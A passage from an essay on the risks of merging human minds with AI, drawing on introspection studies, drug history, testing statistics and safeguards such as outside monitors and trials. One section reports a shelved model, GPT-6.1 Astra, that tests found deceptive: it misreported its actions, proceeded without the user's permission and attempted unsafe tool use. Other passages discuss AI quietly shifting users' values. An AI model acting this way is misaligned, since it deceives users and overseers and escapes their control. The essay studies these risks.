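*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for introspection, from five studies with 1,144 people. In three of the studies, participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, which differed in nine ways, and then said how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers compared these reports with the importance of each feature as calculated from the choices. The average correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the match was still good without them. Other people who saw all the choices were less accurate about the reasons than the choosers were, so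 the choosers seem to have had some inside knowledge.

The two sets of results are compatible. In Morris's studies, every relevant feature was listed and nobody tampered with the choices, whereas the stockings and the swapped photographs involved influences that people weren't looking for. People seem to know fairly well how they weigh the reasons in front of them but are poor at noticing what else affected the result. An AI system that decides the order in which a person sees her options would influence her much as the position of the stockings influenced people in that study.

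### What follows from a brain's having no owner

Opponents of merging can answer that a brain has no outside owner, receives no remote updates and serves no commercial purpose. A woman's brain may mislead her when she buys a car, but nobody has a financial reason to make it do so and hide the fact. Brains are also much alike, so people have had thousands of years to learn how they fail. Her friends know, for example, that she shouldn't make big decisions when she is exhausted.

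This answer proves that a company's AI system carries dangers that a brain does not, but it does not prove that brains are safe. Evolution favoured brains that helped people have surviving children, not necessarily brains that made them happy, and some people's brains give them delusions or addictions. We rely on our brains anyway because we have no alternative. An AI system is optional, so people's trust in their brains tells us little about whether they should merge with AI.

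The answer also does not show that inspection is necessary. Suppose a charity gives a woman her own AI model, which runs on her computer, never changes and earns nobody any money. She still cannot understand its weights, but if she still has reason to worry, it must be because training may have produced faults nobody intended. If she could instead inspect a company's model perfectly today, the company could still replace it tomorrow. The comparison with brains therefore supports user control and fixed software more than it supports inspection.

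The experiments on introspection help the defender of merging by showing that people can function without understanding their own minds. But if people rarely notice when someone swaps a photograph in front of them, a merged person can't count on noticing when software changes her choices. Johansson and colleagues knew about all the swaps only because they had arranged and recorded them.

### Drugs that worked before anyone knew how

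Medicine is a better comparison than the brain, because people choose whether to take a drug and companies make money from it. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until 1971, when the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Until then, it was still reasonable to take aspirin for a headache, because people had good evidence that it usually worked and seldom did serious harm.

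Doctors have also discovered and stopped harm without knowing its mechanism. The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In 1961 doctors linked it to babies born with malformed limbs, and the manufacturer withdrew it, though too late for thousands of children. Researchers did not identify the protein through which it does this damage until 2010.

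A change in someone's values is harder to see than a malformed limb, but medicine has some experience of such changes too. Dopamine agonists, a group of drugs for Parkinson's disease, make some patients gamble, shop or seek sex compulsively. A patient may not connect this with her tablets, because to her it just feels like wanting to gamble. Doctors knew that the drugs imitate dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use as a signal, but they discovered the problem by noticing what patients did. They now ask patients and their families about such behaviour, and lowering the dose often stops it.

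These cases show that people can sometimes find a harmful process without inspection, but not that the same methods would work for a large AI model. Every aspirin tablet contains the same substance, so what doctors learn from one patient usually applies to the next, and the tablet doesn't adjust itself to what the patient says. Doctors also know which compulsions to look for in someone taking a dopamine agonist. But an AI system could favour a bank in one conversation and a political party in another, and behave perfectly well with a different user. A brain stimulator that delivers a fixed pattern of current resembles a drug much more than an AI assistant does.

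### Three million suggestions

Testing can show how a system behaves even if nobody can explain it. Suppose it gives a harmful suggestion with probability p each time, and that each trial is independent of the others. The chance of n trials with no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that n flawless trials leave reasonably possible, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5%:

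(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n when n is large

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The bound is therefore about 1% after 300 such trials, and lowering it to one in a million requires 3 million.

If a system makes ten suggestions a minute for sixteen hours a day, its user receives 9,600 of them. To test it through her own use she would need

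3,000,000 ÷ 9,600 ≈ 312 days

without a single failure. Even then, a system that failed exactly once in a million times would give her a harmful suggestion every 104 days on average. If one failure occurred during the test, she would need about 4.7 million trials in total to reach the same bound.

An update restarts the count because the earlier trials tested the old version. With monthly updates, she would never get past 288,000 trials, which gives a bound of about one in 96,000. Starting from zero may be too strict, since a small correction probably leaves most of the system's behaviour unchanged. But working out how many of the old trials still count requires knowing what the update changed, which is hard to find out without inspecting the software.

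A company could run enough trials without much difficulty. A thousand users would make 3 million trials in five hours, and computers could generate test conversations even faster. The assumptions behind the formula are harder to satisfy. The trials have to resemble real use, and a million conversations about shopping are little evidence of how a system will advise someone whose marriage is failing. Failures may also come in clusters, as they would if the system were harmless until a sponsor paid for a campaign.

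Someone also has to recognise each failure. If reviewers catch only a fraction d of failures, the bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / (d × n)

Johansson's participants caught at most 26% of the swaps. Reviewers who did no better would need about 11.5 million apparently flawless trials, or 1,200 days of one person's use. Some harm also can't be counted as individual failures. A reviewer who judges suggestions one at a time will pass every sound argument, even if the system only offers arguments for one side.

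Testing can still find serious problems before anyone has explained them. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and at times did not accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations.

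Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause after it stopped the release. The company therefore knew enough to stop the release without knowing why the model had got worse. This is good evidence against the premise that only inspection can find a harmful process.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence that testing would make a merger safe. Cancelling a release protects people who don't yet depend on the model, but someone whose implant already ran it would have needed a repair or an older version. Testers can compare a model's report of its actions with a record of what it did, but there is no record of what a user would have thought without her AI system. Testing also can't show that no problems were missed. OpenAI was still reviewing what its newer models had done during testing and said it might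 find further incidents, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

The model had improved in one respect, by leaving fewer tasks unfinished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted limits and letting it push through obstacles. Customers will notice an unfinished task sooner than an inaccurate report, so a company under more commercial pressure might have released the model.

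### When the fault affects the judge

Testing needs someone who can tell a good suggestion from a bad one. The people who tested GPT-6.1 Astra could compare its behaviour with standards that did not come from the model. A merged person has to judge the system with a mind that the system helps to run. If it has changed her values, she will judge the change by her new values and may well approve of it. A faulty car doesn't make its driver approve of the fault, so this problem is unique to merging, or at least far worse there.

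People are less likely to notice a change in their values if it happens in small steps. Suppose a woman rates how much she values her privacy from 0 to 100 each week, and notices a drop only if it is at least five points since the previous week. If a system lowered her rating by one point a week, it would fall from 80 to 40 in 40 weeks without her noticing anything wrong at any review.

People can change their opinions without noticing. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own views. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write them tended to move towards the essay's position. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, these people gave their new opinion, while a control group remembered their old opinions accurately. The researchers could detect the change only because they had asked for everyone's opinion beforehand.

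A warning may not protect a user. In a thesis on choice blindness, Vogel found that people still missed false feedback even when they were told to detect it. *People confabulate with high confidence* links confident false explanations to decisions that had weak support in the first place. If that holds outside the laboratory, a system could most easily change the choices a user is least sure about, which are also the ones she is most likely to ask its advice on.

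A person could write down her values before the merger and compare them later, but this would show only whether they had changed. Suppose she reads last year's note about the importance of privacy and now finds it naive. She may have outgrown the opinion because the system gave her good reasons, or the system may have kept opposing reasons from her. To find out, someone would have to examine what the system had been doing. Inspection is hardest to replace here, although a complete log of what the system showed her and what it left out might be enough, without any explanation of its weights.

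Defenders of merging could object that marriage, education and religion also change the standards by which people judge them. A religious convert, for example, approves of her conversion partly because she has converted. That is true, so the problem can't be a decisive objection to every deep influence. But a convert usually still hears from relatives and colleagues who don't share her faith. An AI system that filtered her reading, drafted her letters and suggested her replies could affect nearly all of these outside influences too.

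### What could stand in for inspection

A safeguard against altered judgement has to work even when the person sees no reason to use it. An off switch that only she can press does not protect her if she is content.

Outside monitors are a better safeguard. A woman could describe her values before the merger, list the changes that would worry her, and authorise her sister or her doctor to switch the system off if they occurred. Ulysses made a similar arrangement when he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders until they had passed the Sirens. But her sister might be wrong. If the woman decides to leave her husband, a sister who disapproves of divorce may blame the implant, and switching it off would then override a decision that was really hers. Monitors therefore need clear conditions for acting, agreed in advance, and perhaps a second person to confirm that they have been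 met.

An AI system could also do the monitoring, but nobody could fully inspect that system either. If two monitors each miss one fault in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one fault in a hundred. But similar models with similar training data may miss the same faults, in which case the second would add very little. At least one monitor should be a person who doesn't rely on the same system.

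Limits on writing to the brain are more dependable because engineers can build them into the hardware. An implant without a stimulation circuit cannot stimulate neurons, whatever its software does, and any competent engineer can confirm that the circuit is missing. This protects the user's judgement from direct interference without requiring anyone to understand the AI model. The AI could still persuade her, since writing assistants have shifted people's opinions in experiments through text alone. If a device has to stimulate neurons, a small verified program can cap the current, but even a safe current could produce an unwelcome desire.

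Reversibility helps most when it is automatic. An assistant could switch itself off for one week in every three months, so that its user had to make decisions alone and could compare them with those she made with its help. She would then choose whether to restart it. A week of silence would be too much to ask of somebody who speaks through an implant, but the device could stop suggesting words during that week and still decode her own.

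Switching the system off for a week at a time would reveal only influence that fades within the week. People who had worked with a biased AI system kept making its mistakes when they worked alone, so a changed opinion might easily last longer than that. After years of dependence, a user might also find the week so hard that she restarted the system regardless of what it had done to her.

A change to software is easier to undo than a habit. If the company keeps the old version of a speech decoder, an independent laboratory can run last month's brain recordings through both the old and new versions and examine every sentence that differs. Much of the evidence from earlier trials would then still apply after an update. This comparison would work less well for an AI assistant, because each reply changes what the user says next.

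Staged trials begin with a few people and removable devices, and continue only if nothing goes wrong. Neuralink reports no serious device-related harm in more than 30 participants, but by the statistical rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one in ten. With 3,000 participants and still no serious harm, that upper limit would fall to one in a thousand.

To detect altered values, researchers could randomly give some volunteers the system and put others on a waiting list, then measure everyone's values before the trial and a year later. Both groups would live through the same elections and get a year older, so the system probably caused any large difference between them, even if no participant had noticed a change. This is the best available answer to the problem of the altered judge because it doesn't ask people to judge themselves. If the system pushed half its users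 one way and half the other, the averages might not move, so researchers would also have to compare the spread of values in each group. And even if a trial showed that the system changes people in general, it wouldn't show whether any particular user had changed because of it.

These safeguards still require someone to examine something, such as a circuit, a log or trial results. The second premise is therefore too strong, but a weaker version holds: people she trusts must have some way to detect harm that doesn't depend on the system's reports or on a judgement it may have altered.

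### A verdict for each degree of merger

With the weaker premise, the argument rules out only some mergers. The verdicts below apply to late 2026 and depend partly on what a person would lose by refusing.

| Degree | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional tool | Safe for most purposes | She can check important answers elsewhere |
| Constant assistant | Acceptable with precautions | It may shift her opinions unnoticed, but she can stop and consult other people |
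| Implant that reads | Acceptable for some people with severe disabilities; not for healthy people | It can restore speech or control, and she can notice many of its errors |
| Implant that also writes | Acceptable for some simple stimulators that treat serious illness; unsafe if an unexplained AI model shapes thoughts or desires | It could alter the judgement she needs to detect a fault |
| Gradual replacement | Unsafe | She can't go back, and no test would show that her experience had survived |
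| Uploading | Unsafe | Whoever runs the computer could change her without leaving her an independent brain to judge with |

The constant assistant is the hardest to judge because the risk depends so much on how a person uses it. Someone who drafts letters with it all day keeps most of the protection she needs if she makes her own decisions about money, health and politics, and argues about them with friends. She has very little if she and her friends ask the assistant what to think about all of these. She may then be in more danger of losing her own judgement than a person whose implant moves a cursor, even though she has had no surgery and can cancel her account at any time.

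Requiring full inspection is too strict for an implant that reads brain activity. For a woman who can't otherwise make herself understood, the device is a reasonable choice if it has good trial results, a screen shows her each sentence before the computer speaks it, and she is told about updates. She doesn't need an explanation of every weight in the language model. A healthy person would take on the surgical risks for a benefit he can mostly get from a keyboard, so the implant is unsafe for him even if its software is perfect.

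The argument is strongest against an implant in which a large AI model decides how to stimulate the parts of the brain involved in reasoning or desire. Outside monitors and randomised trials could reduce the danger, but no one has run such trials, and the person with the implant might be the last to notice a fault. The argument is weaker against a fixed stimulator for tremor, because doctors can measure the tremor, ask the patient's family about changes in behaviour and turn the current down.

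Gradual replacement and uploading would be unsafe now even if people could inspect every part, because nobody has shown that either procedure works. That could change for someone with a fatal brain disease if surgeons had good evidence from earlier patients.
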